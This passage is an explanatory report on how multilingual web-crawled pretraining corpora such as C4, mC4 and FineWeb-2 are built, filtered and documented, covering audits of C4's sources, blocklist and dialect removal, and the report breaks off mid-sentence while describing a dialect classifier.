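# Documenting multilingual web-crawled text corpora: what audits have found, and why covering many languages does not mean covering many cultures

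## How is a multilingual corpus made from a web crawl, and what can it represent?

A language model first learns to predict words from a very large body of text, its pretraining corpus, most of which usually comes from the public web. A multilingual corpus holds web text in many languages, from a dozen to more than a thousand, with a separate folder for each. A few of the largest companies collect the pages with their own software. Almost everyone else who publishes details of their training data appears to start from Common Crawl's archive, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024). Common Crawl is a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. It publishes a free new snapshot of the web about once a month, and the October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages.

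The raw archive is full of menus, error messages, spam and pornography, so corpus makers cut it down before anyone trains a model on it. We can trace this process with the example of an Arabic page that has a recipe for Thanksgiving pumpkin pie with bourbon in the filling, which a publisher has translated from an American recipe site and put on a .com address.

### From a page to a corpus

A page can enter the corpus only if Common Crawl's program fetches it, and the program does not visit the whole web. It gives priority to addresses with a high harmonic centrality, a score that rises as fewer links separate a site from the rest of the web. It also obeys robots.txt, the file where a site's owner lists pages such programs should not fetch. In one announcement, Common Crawl described a search of up to six links outward from the homepages of the top 60 million hosts and domains, with 2 million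 pages in 130 languages as extra starting points. An American recipe brand with an Arabic edition attracts plenty of links, so its pie recipe has a good chance of being fetched, but a home cook's blog in Aswan with no links pointing to it may never be. According to Baack, Common Crawl's staff stress that the archive is neither the entire web nor a representative sample of it.

The crawl saves each page's code, so the text has to be extracted. In Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the compressed raw pages take up 84.78 tebibytes and the plain text from them takes up 5.84. Some corpus makers prefer to extract the text themselves. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) went back to the raw files, dropped addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, and used a tool called trafilatura to extract text from the rest.

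Next a classifier guesses the language, typically from short sequences of letters, and attaches a confidence score. The guess decides which folder the page goes into. If the classifier has no label for a language, pages in that language either drop out or land in some other language's folder. Corpus makers also choose a score below which they throw a page away, and a single cut-off suits some languages badly, because a language with a close relative gets lower scores throughout. Penedo and colleagues therefore set the cut-off separately for each language, at

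max{0.3, min{0.9, median − standard deviation}},

where the median and standard deviation describe the scores of all pages with that label. They arrived at the formula by training small models on text filtered at different cut-offs. Arabic did best above 0.8, so the pie recipe needs a confident classification. Swahili did best around 0.3, and even that low bar removed almost 65% of the pages with a Swahili label.

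The next rules apply to lines and whole documents. C4, an English corpus from Google, kept only lines that ended in an English punctuation mark, which removes menus and buttons but would also remove a list of ingredients. Many languages do not use those marks, so when Xue, Constant and colleagues built mC4, C4's multilingual counterpart, for *mT5* (2020), they instead required each page to have at least three lines of 200 or more characters. The pie recipe passes if its method has three paragraphs of that length and fails if its steps are short. The rule is crude, but it helps. Without it, the average accuracy of one of their models fell from 81.1% to 79.1% on XNLI, a test in 15 languages of whether one sentence follows from another.

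Penedo and colleagues adapted such rules to each language, because an average word length that suggests gibberish in German may be normal in Chinese. If a language had its own Wikipedia, they used it to set several of the thresholds, so even a recipe is judged by thresholds based on encyclopedia prose. They also required every document to contain at least two of the language's most common words.

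C4 and mC4 also remove any page that contains even one word from a public list of obscenities. This blocklist removes harmless pages too, including some from LGBTQ communities.

The last step is to remove duplicates. For mC4, Xue and colleagues deleted lines that recurred across documents. Penedo and colleagues used MinHash, a method that compares documents by their overlapping five-word sequences and groups the near-copies, and kept one document from each group. They also recorded the size of each group, because documents with a moderate number of copies tended to be better text, and they recommend repeating some documents up to ten times in training. Both teams removed duplicates within one language at a time. The English original of the pie recipe and its Arabic translation share no five-word sequences and are stored in different folders, so both stay in the corpus, as would translations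 into thirty more languages.

### The main corpora

C4, released in 2019, draws on a single snapshot from April of that year. One month was enough because English is so plentiful on the web. For mC4, Xue and colleagues needed all 71 snapshots available at the time, and they included every language with at least 10,000 pages left after filtering. OSCAR, from the French institute Inria and the Sorbonne, is another early multilingual corpus from the same archive, and CulturaX is a later one with several rounds of cleaning. FineWeb, from the company Hugging Face, is English only, while FineWeb-2 covers other languages. The makers of FineWeb-2 classified about 40% of all the documents they extracted as English and started from the remaining 60%. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) counted 30.9 billion documents in the two corpora together, only about 5 billion of them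 in FineWeb-2.

| Corpus | Year | Languages | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2019 | English | about 750 GB | Xue and colleagues |
| OSCAR | 2019 | multilingual | – | Common Crawl |
| mC4 | 2020 | 101 | 6.6 billion pages, 6.3 trillion tokens | Xue and colleagues |
| CulturaX | 2023 | at most 176, the range of its classifier | – | Penedo and colleagues |
| FineWeb | 2024 | English | about 26 billion documents | Al Ghussin and colleagues |
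| FineWeb-2 | 2025 | 1,868 language–script pairs | 5 billion documents, 20 TB | Penedo and colleagues |

(Tokens are the words and word fragments into which a model splits text.)

The counts in the language column are not directly comparable. The mC4 paper reports 101 languages, but its classifier produced 107 labels because Russian, Hindi, Japanese, Greek, Chinese and Bulgarian each have a second folder for text in Latin letters. Hugging Face's *mC4* download page lists 108 because it adds a folder for text in an unknown language. FineWeb-2 counts each pairing of a language with a script, so Standard Arabic has separate entries for Arabic and Latin letters. Unlike mC4, FineWeb-2 sets no minimum size for an entry. Only 203 of its 1,868 entries contain at least 10,000 documents, so on mC4's terms it covers roughly twice as many languages as mC4, rather than the eighteen times as many suggested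 by the headline figures. About a third of the entries contain no more than 100 documents, and in 70% of the entries, more than half the documents come from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia.

Developers still use nearly all of these corpora. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models from November, describes a training mix with about 7% multilingual text, in 17 languages. It lists FineWeb-2, CulturaX and C4 among its Hindi sources, and OSCAR among its Arabic sources. The South African corpus in *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) combines mC4 and CulturaX with other collections. *MIXAR* (2026) describes a model trained on mC4 text in eight large languages. Hugging Face has marked its old mC4 page as deprecated, but only to direct users to another page, which hosts the same files alongside C4. That shared page is presumably why *K2-Horizon* lists C4, an English-only corpus,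 as a source of Hindi.

### How often each language comes up in training

A corpus does not settle how much of each language a model learns from. If developers draw pages at random from mC4, English swamps the rest. If they draw equally from every language, the small folders run out and start again, many times over. Xue and colleagues called the choice a zero-sum game and settled on a compromise for mT5, the model for which they had built mC4. They drew text from language L with probability

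p(L) ∝ |L|^α, with α = 0.3,

where |L| is the number of examples in that language. An exponent of 1 would keep the natural proportions, and an exponent of 0 would make all languages equal. At 0.3, a language with 1,000 times as much text comes up only about 8 times as often, because 1,000^0.3 ≈ 7.9. German and Punjabi are a real case. mC4 has 397 million German pages and 0.4 million Punjabi ones, while German made up 3.05% of mT5's training text and Punjabi 0.37%.

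They tried other exponents. At 0.7, accuracy on XNLI rose from 81.5% to 82.8% for Russian and fell from 75.4% to 70.6% for Swahili. At 0.2, accuracy rose slightly for Urdu and fell for most other languages. *MIXAR* used no boosting and kept mC4's own proportions, which is easier to defend with eight large languages than with a hundred.

Boosting small languages means that the model sees their text repeatedly. mT5 trained on about a trillion tokens, of which some 30 billion were German, less than a tenth of the German available. It also trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Punjabi, but the Punjabi folder holds only 0.6 billion, so the model went through it about six times. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) reports that the figure passes 100 for the smallest languages. An Arabic page such as the pie recipe had less than a one-in-three chance of coming up once. The same page in Yoruba,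 the smallest language in mC4, would have come up many times, and so would any errors in its folder, such as English spam that the classifier had mistaken for Yoruba.

Repeating text that much harms a model even when the text is good. The model begins to memorise the pages, including private details, and gets worse at text it was not trained on. Chung and colleagues saw this happen with Yoruba as models grew. The model size called Large showed no obvious sign of it, the next size up showed a little, and the largest showed it clearly. Earlier researchers may have missed the problem because they compared exponents on smaller models or in shorter training runs.

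Their remedy is to cap the number of passes through each language's text. They start with the language that has the least text and calculate its share of the training budget if all languages split it equally. If using that share would take more passes than the cap allows, the language gets the maximum number of passes, and the rest of its share is divided among the remaining languages. They then repeat this for the next smallest language. Under this rule Chinese and English can get equal shares of training, although mC4 has 70 times as much English. Models trained this way did better than those trained with the usual rule when tested on TyDi QA, a set of questions that native speakers wrote in their own languages. The cap limits the damage from a bad folder but does not improve the text in it.

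### Four things a page can represent

These tools all sort pages by language, but the pie recipe could also represent a place, a group of people or a viewpoint. Its language is Arabic. Its place of origin is harder to determine, because the publisher may be in the United States, the translator in Jordan, the server in Ireland and most of the readers in the Gulf, and the .com address doesn't indicate where any of them are. (Al Ghussin and colleagues describe a similar case, an Arabic page of Egyptian recipes with a .com address, delivered by a French network.) The pie recipe is about American families in late November, and it is written from the viewpoint of a cook who sees no need to comment on bourbon in a dessert.

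A page's language, subject and viewpoint can change separately. If the translator leaves out the bourbon, the viewpoint shifts a little, but the language and subject stay the same. If an Egyptian cook writes in English about koshari for Egyptians abroad, the page goes into the English folder, though little about it is American or British.

Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*, a survey of how culture enters language technology, explain why a language label leaves so much out. They describe four ways in which cultures differ in their use of language:

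- Form and style, or how people put things. A Polish speaker can politely offer help with an imperative that would sound rude in English.
- Common ground, the knowledge that a writer takes for granted in a reader. The pie recipe assumes that everyone knows what Thanksgiving is and has a measuring cup.
- Aboutness, the topics that people care to write about. Beer reviews are a standard source of test data for software that detects opinions, and they mean little where nobody drinks beer.
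- Values. Where religion forbids alcohol, the same reviews may offend.

Translation changes the words and may change the style. The other three mostly stay the same unless the translator deliberately rewrites the page for new readers. Place is rightly left off the list because where a page comes from is at best a clue to the rest.

A text's language is also often a good clue to the culture it comes from. Hershcovich and colleagues call language and culture intertwined, and note that the levels of formality in Japanese reflect the hierarchy of Japanese society. An Arabic folder surely contains more about life in Arab countries than an English folder of the same size. But culture varies a great deal among speakers of English or Spanish, and the Nordic countries have much of their culture in common despite speaking several languages. Hershcovich and colleagues conclude that a growing volume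 of multilingual data "does not guarantee cross-cultural representation".

The corpora keep little information that would help anyone check what they represent. A record in mC4 has three fields: the text, the web address and the time of the crawl. The folder gives the language and the address hints at the place, but no field describes the people or viewpoint represented, so an auditor has to work those out from the text. In June 2026, Common Crawl's director wrote in *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) that the archive should represent the open web in "Language, Community, and Culture". The work he then lists, on language identification, multilingual data quality and support for underrepresented languages, is nearly all about language.

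## What do data statements and datasheets ask, and what can a web crawl answer?

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed that a language dataset come with a data statement describing its texts and the people behind them. Others can then judge where software trained on the dataset is likely to work and what biases it may pick up. Medical researchers similarly describe the people who took part in a trial, so that doctors can judge whether the results apply to their own patients.

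Developers often train software on one group's language and then use it on another's. Bender and Friedman cite speech recognisers that work better for people who resemble the speakers in the training data. They also cite a system that marked down reviews of Mexican restaurants because the word "Mexican" often appeared near negative words in its training text. Papers of the time contained little to help readers foresee such failures. In surveys of papers from two conferences, in 2009 and 2015, between 33% and 81% did not name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English.

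### What goes into a data statement

The original version has nine fields:

- Curation rationale: which texts the makers chose, and why. Users need this to work out what other kinds of text a system might handle, especially if the dataset is too large to read.
- Language variety: a standard tag such as en-US, and a description such as "English as spoken in Palo Alto, California". Dialects differ in structure, and software that suits one may fail on another.
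- Speaker demographic: age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status, the number of speakers and any speech disorders. Word choice and grammar vary with these.
- Annotator demographic: similar details about the people who labelled the text, whose own experience of language affects their judgements.
- Speech situation: the time and place, whether people spoke or wrote, whether they edited the result, and the audience they had in mind. People talk differently to friends and to strangers.
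- Text characteristics: genre and topic, which influence vocabulary and structure.
- Recording quality, for audio and video.
- Other relevant information, such as the demographics of the people who selected the texts.
- Provenance appendix: the data statements of any older datasets that went into the new one.

The full statement belongs in the paper that introduces the dataset. Anyone who later uses the dataset includes a 60-to-100-word summary and a pointer to the full version.

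The fields in data statements changed once people tried to fill them in. *Data Statements* (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024) describes a 2020 workshop for which 38 practitioners from 16 countries brought 29 datasets to document. Participants interviewed each other about their data, which worked better than writing alone. Several used the recording field for problems other than audio quality, such as errors in scanned text and dead links, so the organisers widened it and renamed it "capture quality".

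The current version of the data statement has 17 fields. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, advise dataset makers to start drafting the statement before they collect anything, because it is hard to find out later who the speakers were. That advice is difficult to follow for a corpus like mC4, whose makers did not collect the pages themselves.

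### What goes into a datasheet

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took their model from the electronics industry, where each component comes with a sheet on its operating characteristics and recommended use. Their questions apply to any kind of data, including photographs, and follow a dataset from conception to upkeep. A journal published the revised version in 2021. It has seven groups of questions:

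- Motivation: who made the dataset, for what purpose and with whose money. Makers have to spell out their reasons, and readers learn of any funding interests.
- Composition: what the items are, how many there are, whether they are a representative sample, and whether any are private or offensive. Users need this to decide whether the dataset suits their task. Some of the questions also bear on European privacy law.
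- Collection process: how and when the makers got the data, and whether the people in it knew and consented. The answers can also help someone else build a similar dataset.
- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: what the makers changed or removed, and whether they kept the raw data. Some tasks need information that cleaning destroys, such as word order.
- Uses: what people have done with the dataset, and what nobody should do with it. This helps users avoid harmful applications.
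- Distribution: who can get the dataset, and under which licence or legal restrictions. Makers should settle this before they release it.
- Maintenance: who hosts the dataset, corrects it and announces changes. Makers have to plan the upkeep and tell users about the plan.

Gebru and colleagues revised the datasheet questions over about two years, partly by watching product teams at two American technology companies try to answer them. The teams answered legal and ethical questions more readily when these came up at the relevant stage of the dataset's life, so the researchers removed the separate section for them. After lawyers read a draft, the researchers also stopped asking directly whether a dataset complied with regulations and instead asked for the facts needed to judge compliance.

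The original data statement had little on consent, licences or maintenance, and a datasheet has little on dialect or the setting in which people wrote. For language datasets, Gebru and colleagues suggest adding the questions from Bender and Friedman's data statement to the datasheet. The current data statement has fields for distribution and maintenance.

### A data statement for mC4

A data statement for mC4 could give firm answers for some of the nine original fields and estimates for others, but it could contain very little about the writers.

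| Field | What the statement could contain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Curation rationale | Training text for mT5, a model meant to copy the recipe of an earlier English model in 101 languages; the filters and their settings | Known |
| Language variety | A tag for each folder, such as ru for Russian in Cyrillic and ru-Latn for Russian in Latin letters | Tag known; dialect an estimate at best |
| Speaker demographic | Surveys of a few groups of writers, such as Wikipedia editors | Mostly unknowable |
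| Annotator demographic | No human annotators; a Google classifier called cld3 chose the labels | Known, except for the people whose text trained cld3 |
| Speech situation | Written text; rough dates and places | Medium known; time and place estimated; audience mostly unknowable |
| Text characteristics | Genres and topics, judged from web addresses or a sample of pages | Estimate |
| Recording quality | No recordings; under the later "capture quality", errors from scanning and text extraction | Estimate |
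| Other | The names and employer of the eight people who wrote the mT5 paper | Known |
| Provenance appendix | Common Crawl's release notes for 71 snapshots | Partly known |

From the curation rationale, a reader can learn exactly how pages were selected but almost nothing about what kinds of pages they were. Xue and colleagues did not choose particular sources, such as a recipe site or a newspaper. They kept a page if it passed the length and obscenity filters and cld3 was at least 70% confident of its main language. For English, C4's makers had used a different classifier and required 99% confidence.

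The language tags are also too broad. McMillan-Major and Bender consider "American English" too vague and prefer something like "Northeastern American English". mC4's English tag doesn't distinguish American English from other varieties, and its Spanish tag covers both Madrid and Mexico City. Someone could estimate the dialects with a dialect classifier, but only in languages that have one.

Speaker demographics are the hardest field to fill in for a web crawl. Bender and Friedman, who count writers as speakers, acknowledge that precise demographics may be unavailable for web text. With mC4 we can't even count the writers, because one person may have written many pages and a page with comments may have many authors.

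If no one has asked the speakers about themselves, McMillan-Major and Bender recommend estimating their demographics from studies of a larger population, such as a survey of the gender of Wikipedia editors. They advise against software that guesses gender from names. Their method could work for the Wikipedia pages in mC4 if a survey covers the right language edition. It is much less promising for people who write Arabic recipe sites, because someone would first have to find and survey them.

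Translation makes speaker demographics harder to document. The Arabic page with the pumpkin pie recipe has an American author and perhaps a Jordanian translator, and both are speakers in Bender and Friedman's sense. If software translated it, the closest rule in McMillan-Major and Bender's guide is the one for synthetic text, which calls for the demographics of the people whose writing trained the software. That writing may well come from another web crawl, for which those demographics would also be missing.

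Parts of the speech situation are easier to document. The pages are written text, although some must be transcripts of speech. The crawl date is the latest date a page could have been written. For C4, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, estimated the date of writing from when the Internet Archive, a library of old web pages, first recorded the page's address. The Archive had only about 65% of the addresses and sometimes first recorded a page many months after its creation. Dodge and colleagues estimated the place from the server's location, which would put the pie recipe in Ireland. Neither method identifies the intended audience, which for the recipe could be cooks in Riyadh or Arabic speakers in Detroit.

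Missing information for one question can also prevent us from answering another. Bender and Friedman define a speaker's age as their age when they spoke or wrote. Even if we knew the birth year of the pie recipe's author, we could not give their age without a date for the page.

A data statement with this many gaps is still worth writing. Bender and Friedman found with two older datasets that explicitly marking information as "not available" is more informative than omitting it, and McMillan-Major and Bender warn that missing information "is not a reason to forgo creating documentation". When Gebru and colleagues wrote a datasheet for a well-known set of film reviews that other people had collected, they answered several questions by saying that they did not know. For mC4, the blanks would at least keep readers from assuming that the populations behind its 101 languages are all well described.

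A datasheet for mC4 would leave fewer questions unanswered, but it would have to disclose that nobody asked the writers for consent. Gebru and colleagues treat any text written by people as data about people, so their questions on notice and consent apply to all 6.6 billion pages. Site owners can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay out, but someone who left a comment under a recipe has no such option.

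### Documentation designed for a crawl

Dodge and colleagues concluded that many existing recommendations, such as reporting who wrote the text, do not transfer easily to crawls. They proposed three levels of documentation, all of which can be produced from the files themselves.

Documentation starts with the metadata, which cover the websites and internet domains that supplied the text, when the pages probably appeared and where their servers are. These details can quickly expose a wrong guess about a corpus. For example, the website that supplied the most text to C4 is Google's patent search.

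In the included text, Dodge and colleagues looked for machine-generated text, copies of the tests used to score models, and bias in how the corpus describes ethnic groups. They did not try to identify who wrote the documents, which they considered infeasible and ethically questionable. To learn whose English the corpus contained, they used a classifier that assigns documents to dialects. The classifier was trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and on US census data on race and ethnicity, so its results are estimates about dialect and only indirect evidence about people.

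The last level, excluded text, is the most useful addition. A datasheet has questions about cleaning, but a list of filters does not show what text they removed. Dodge and colleagues produced three versions of C4 and compared them. The version with only a language filter has 1.1 billion documents, the version with every filter except the obscenity blocklist has 395 million, and the finished corpus has 365 million. The blocklist alone removed about 30 million documents, and anyone can examine a sample of them to judge whether they should have been removed. This requires keeping the rejected pages or being able to reproduce them, and just running the scripts that recreate C4 costs thousands of dollars.

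The makers of a multilingual corpus need to repeat all three levels of documentation for every language, and Dodge and colleagues warn that their methods may not transfer. Language classifiers work best on English, and the dialect classifier doesn't work for Swahili. But web addresses are available for every language, and so are rejected pages if the makers keep them. The scheme replaces questions that no crawl can answer with ones that can be answered given time and money.

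### Is a corpus ever too large to document?

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Shmitchell warned of "documentation debt", which builds up when developers leave datasets undocumented until they are too large to document afterwards. They recommended that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as that budget allows them to document.

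EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, assembled the Pile in 2020 from 22 sources, most of them in English, and published a datasheet about a year later. The datasheet could describe each source separately, which is fairly easy for a collection of medical papers or court opinions. But one of the 22 sources is a filtered part of Common Crawl, and the people who wrote its text are as hard to identify as those who wrote mC4's.

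BigScience, an international research project coordinated by Hugging Face, documented more of its corpus while building it. The corpus, ROOTS, was finished in 2022 and has 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Participants proposed and catalogued sources they knew, and speakers of the languages helped set the filters. But more than a third of the text came from OSCAR, another filtered crawl. For that part, BigScience could document its filters well, but it could not report the writers' ages or first languages, or whether they had consented.

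So is the claim right? It depends on what we want to know. If the question is what share of a folder is readable text in the right language, the size of the folder hardly matters. A random sample of 400 pages gives the share to within about 5 percentage points, 95% of the time, because the margin of error is at most

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) ≈ 0.049,

and the number of pages in the folder does not appear in the formula. The same 400 pages would do for mC4's German folder and for its Punjabi one, which is about a thousandth of the size. For all 107 folders, people would have to read 42,800 pages. At a minute a page, that is about 18 weeks of full-time work for one person, although it would take many people to cover the languages. Dodge and colleagues mention a group of 51 volunteers, with 70 languages between them, who checked samples from five multilingual corpora. A developer that can afford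 to train a model on a trillion tokens can afford this.

Samples tend to miss rare content. Suppose that one page in 100,000 contains someone's private medical details. A sample of 400 pages will almost certainly include none of them, but mC4 would have about 66,000. Finding those requires searching the whole corpus, which takes more work the larger the corpus is. A larger corpus also increases the harm from whatever the search misses.

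Even a small crawl lacks information about authors. If someone collected only a thousand Arabic recipes from the web, we still wouldn't know who wrote most of them. The argument for documenting early is strongest for this information, because the only reliable ways to get it are to ask the writers or to take text from sources that already have it. I would therefore weaken the claim to say that a corpus of any size can be too poorly documented for a particular use. mC4 may be documented well enough for teaching a model Arabic grammar, but not to support a claim that the model has learned from a cross-section of Arabs.

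### When a good description hides a bad part

Documentation can also be accurate about a whole collection but misleading about one language in it. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, looked for this problem in datasets used to teach or test how models handle harmful content. They divided 21 resources by language, which gave them 25 slices in Hausa, Swahili and French, and checked each slice against the tables in the resource's paper and the downloadable files.

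Their clearest example is UbuntuGuard, a dataset in ten African languages. It put Hausa and Swahili through the same process of machine translation and checking, and set 70 as the lowest acceptable score for translation quality. The Swahili policy documents scored 93.30, the Swahili conversations 96.99 and the Hausa conversations 93.31. The Hausa policy documents scored only 66.37 but were still released. The average of the four scores is 87.5, so a reader who saw only the average would think that everything had passed easily. The Hausa documents fell short even though one native speaker had checked twenty pairs of texts in each language.

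XTREMESPEECH, a hate-speech dataset that covers several countries, has a full data statement, and its makers recruited local fact-checkers as annotators. In the Kenyan part, those annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.13. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means that annotators agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they agree perfectly. If two annotators would agree on half the passages by chance, a kappa of 0.13 means that they agree on about 57%. Labels with so little agreement are a poor guide to what counts as hate speech in Kenya.

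The makers published and discussed the figure, so a careful reader of the paper would find it, but someone who relied on the reputation of the whole dataset would not. Onuoha and colleagues blame the categories. The annotators had to sort passages into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech, a scale meant for comparing countries that may not match the distinctions Kenyans make. This explanation is plausible, but other datasets with better agreement used different texts as well as different categories, so the comparison can't show whether the categories are to blame. The slice is also a mixture, with only about 8% of it purely in Swahili, which shows how easily a country's data can be treated as representing a language.

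Only 6 of the 25 slices came with a published measure of agreement between annotators for that language. One paper describes 986 Hausa prompts, but the download contains only 300. The problems were not always worse for smaller languages. For example, where datasets reported agreement, it was higher for Hausa than for Swahili.

This audit covers three languages, one person graded each slice, and the datasets are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus. But averages are even less informative in a crawl. Punjabi makes up about 0.006% of mC4's pages, so even if every Punjabi page were gibberish, the error rate for the whole corpus would rise by at most about 0.006 percentage points.

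The obvious remedy is a separate data statement for each folder. McMillan-Major and Bender call for this kind of detail when a dataset has distinct categories of text. For mC4 it would mean 107 statements, though many could share the same account of the filters. The guide also tells makers to publish documentation in the languages of the dataset. Punjabi speakers are the people most likely to notice that the Punjabi folder is bad, so there is a reason to do this even if it sounds excessive for a corpus this size.

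### Documentation for software to read

Automation could reduce the work of writing so many statements. Gebru and colleagues oppose it for datasheets, which are meant to make people think about their data. McMillan-Major and colleagues oppose it for data statements on similar grounds. They also advise against making the statements machine-readable, which would probably make them harder for people to read. They make an exception for standard language tags, which a program can use to list the languages that still have no datasets.

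Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, puts a dataset's description, licence, files and record structure into a standard form, so that search engines can find the dataset and training software can load it. An extension has fields for how the makers collected the data, who annotated it and what biases they know about. If corpus makers entered page counts and error rates for each language, a developer could compare hundreds of corpora without reading their papers, but someone would still have to read pages in each language, such as Punjabi, to measure the error rates.

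## What did the audit of C4 find, and whose text did its filters remove?

Two years after Google built C4, Dodge and colleagues audited it using their three levels of documentation. It was one of the first detailed audits of a web corpus. C4 is a good test of whether a corpus that covers a language also covers the people who speak it. Nearly all of its text is in English, so if some groups of English speakers are missing, the choice of languages can't be the reason.

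### Where the text came from

C4's largest source is Google's patent search. Other large sources include Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times*, Al Jazeera, several publishers of open-access science and a stock-advice site. Few of the 25 largest sources were among the 25 most visited sites on the web. C4 also contains 58,394 pages from American military sites and 2,873 from British ones, but the American pages make up only about 34 million of the corpus's 156 billion tokens, or 0.02%.

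Dodge and colleagues estimated which countries the pages came from by looking up the server locations of 175,000 randomly chosen pages. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of them, or about 90,000 pages. India has the second-largest English-speaking population in the world, but its servers hosted only about 3,000 pages, which is 3.4% of the American count and about 1.7% of the whole sample. The Philippines had 0.1% of the American count, Pakistan 0.06%, and Nigeria 0.03%, or roughly 27 pages.

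Those 27 pages can't be a fair measure of how much Nigerians write online. A newspaper in Lagos may rent space in an American data centre, and internet providers keep copies of sites in several countries, so an auditor may find the nearest copy instead of the original. These errors probably inflate the count for the United States, because so many of the data centres are there.

Site owners' descriptions of themselves are a better clue to a site's country. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites and used software to find the places they mention. This gave a country for 63.2% of the sites, and a manual check suggested that about 91% of these labels were right. Country domains such as .uk would have identified the country of only about 10% of the sites. Among the labelled sites, India comes third, after the United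 States and Britain.

### Translated patents, leaked tests and the tone of the text

Software produced some of the English text in C4. Google's patent search machine-translates foreign patents, and more than a tenth of the roughly 90,000 patents in C4 come from offices that require a language other than English, mainly those of Japan, China and South Korea. The true share of translations may be lower, because some of these offices also accept an English version. Many older patents were scanned from paper, so their translations contain scanning errors as well as translation errors.

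C4 also contains parts of the tests that researchers use to score models, including 2% to 25% of the correct answers in five tests of text generation. A model trained on C4 can score well on such items because it has memorized them.

Dodge and colleagues then looked for the source of a known bias. They took a question-answering model built on T5, which was trained on C4, and gave it 294,000 questions that each named people of two ethnicities. One question described an Arab woman and a Jewish woman taking classes together and asked which was a bad driver. Nothing in the question supports either answer, but the model had to choose one. It favoured Jewish people in 67.1% of the questions that named them, and Arabs in 37.0% of those that named Arabs.

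Next they counted the positive and negative words in every paragraph of C4 that mentioned either group. In paragraphs with the word "Jewish", 73.2% of these words were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs with "Arab". This gap of 7.5 percentage points is in the same direction as the model's bias, but it doesn't show that the gap caused the bias. Showing that would require training a second model on text without the gap, which they did not do.

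The size of the gap also depends on the word list and the news source. Two other word lists gave gaps of 2.0 and 1.4 points. The gap was 4.5 points in C4's articles from the *New York Times*, but there was none in those from Al Jazeera, with about 42.5% positive words for both groups. Al Jazeera's low figures suggest that the method partly measures subject matter, since reports about wars contain many negative words whichever group they mention.

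### What the blocklist removed

C4's list of obscenities began as a way to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. In C4, a single use of the word "sex" is enough to remove a long article on sex discrimination law. The list also affected T5's vocabulary, which Google's researchers drew from the filtered text. The vocabulary has no entry for "sex", so T5 processes the word as "s" followed by "ex".

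Dodge and colleagues examined the 30 million documents that only the blocklist had removed, in three steps.

The auditors took a random sample of 100,000 documents that the blocklist had removed and used an algorithm to group them into 50 clusters by their most distinctive words. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law, politics, religion, video games or baby care, and some contained hate speech. If the sample is typical, about 9 million of the removed documents belong in the largely sexual clusters and 21 million in the rest.

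They then tested whether mentions of particular groups made removal more likely. For each of 22 search patterns, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "female", they calculated the pointwise mutual information,

PMI = log [ P(mentioned and removed) / (P(mentioned) × P(removed)) ].

A value of zero means that the blocklist removes pages with the word at the average rate, and a positive value means that it removes them more often. Words for sexual orientation scored highest, well above words for race or ethnicity. The researchers read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones to be inoffensive. Most of the documents in this small sample were sexual or offensive, but there was no good reason to remove the others, several of which were about same-sex marriage or relationships.

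Finally, they used a dialect classifier to compare removal rates for different varieties of English. They assigned every document to its most likely dialect:

| Most likely dialect | Removed by the blocklist | Share of finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

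C4 has so little African American English mainly because of its sources and the filters applied before the blocklist. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, repeated the count and found 447,032 documents in African American English before the blocklist and 280,604 after it. This 37% loss is close to the earlier figure, but even without the blocklist, these documents would make up only 0.11% of the corpus.

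The same list still flags sentences about some groups more often than others on newer web pages. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran it and three other filters on English sentences from a 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, C4's list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It also flagged 99.3% of those that mentioned Central Americans, while two of the other filters flagged 8.1% and 0.4%. The 99.3% rate may come from a batch of similar pornographic pages, and it isn't a reliable estimate of the risk that the list would flag an ordinary article about Guatemala.

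Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. That figure probably overstates how often filters are wrong, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

### Can a classifier trained on tweets judge a web page?

The dialect figures depend on a classifier that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) built from tweets and census data in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. Nobody had labelled the tweets by dialect, so the researchers used each tweet's location to look up the racial and ethnic make-up of the surrounding census area, which typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. They then averaged the demographic figures for each user.

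They assumed that the words in a tweet come from a mixture of four vocabularies, one each for Black, white, Hispanic and Asian residents. An algorithm estimated these vocabularies by reassigning every word hundreds of times. In each round, the probability of assigning a word to vocabulary k was proportional to

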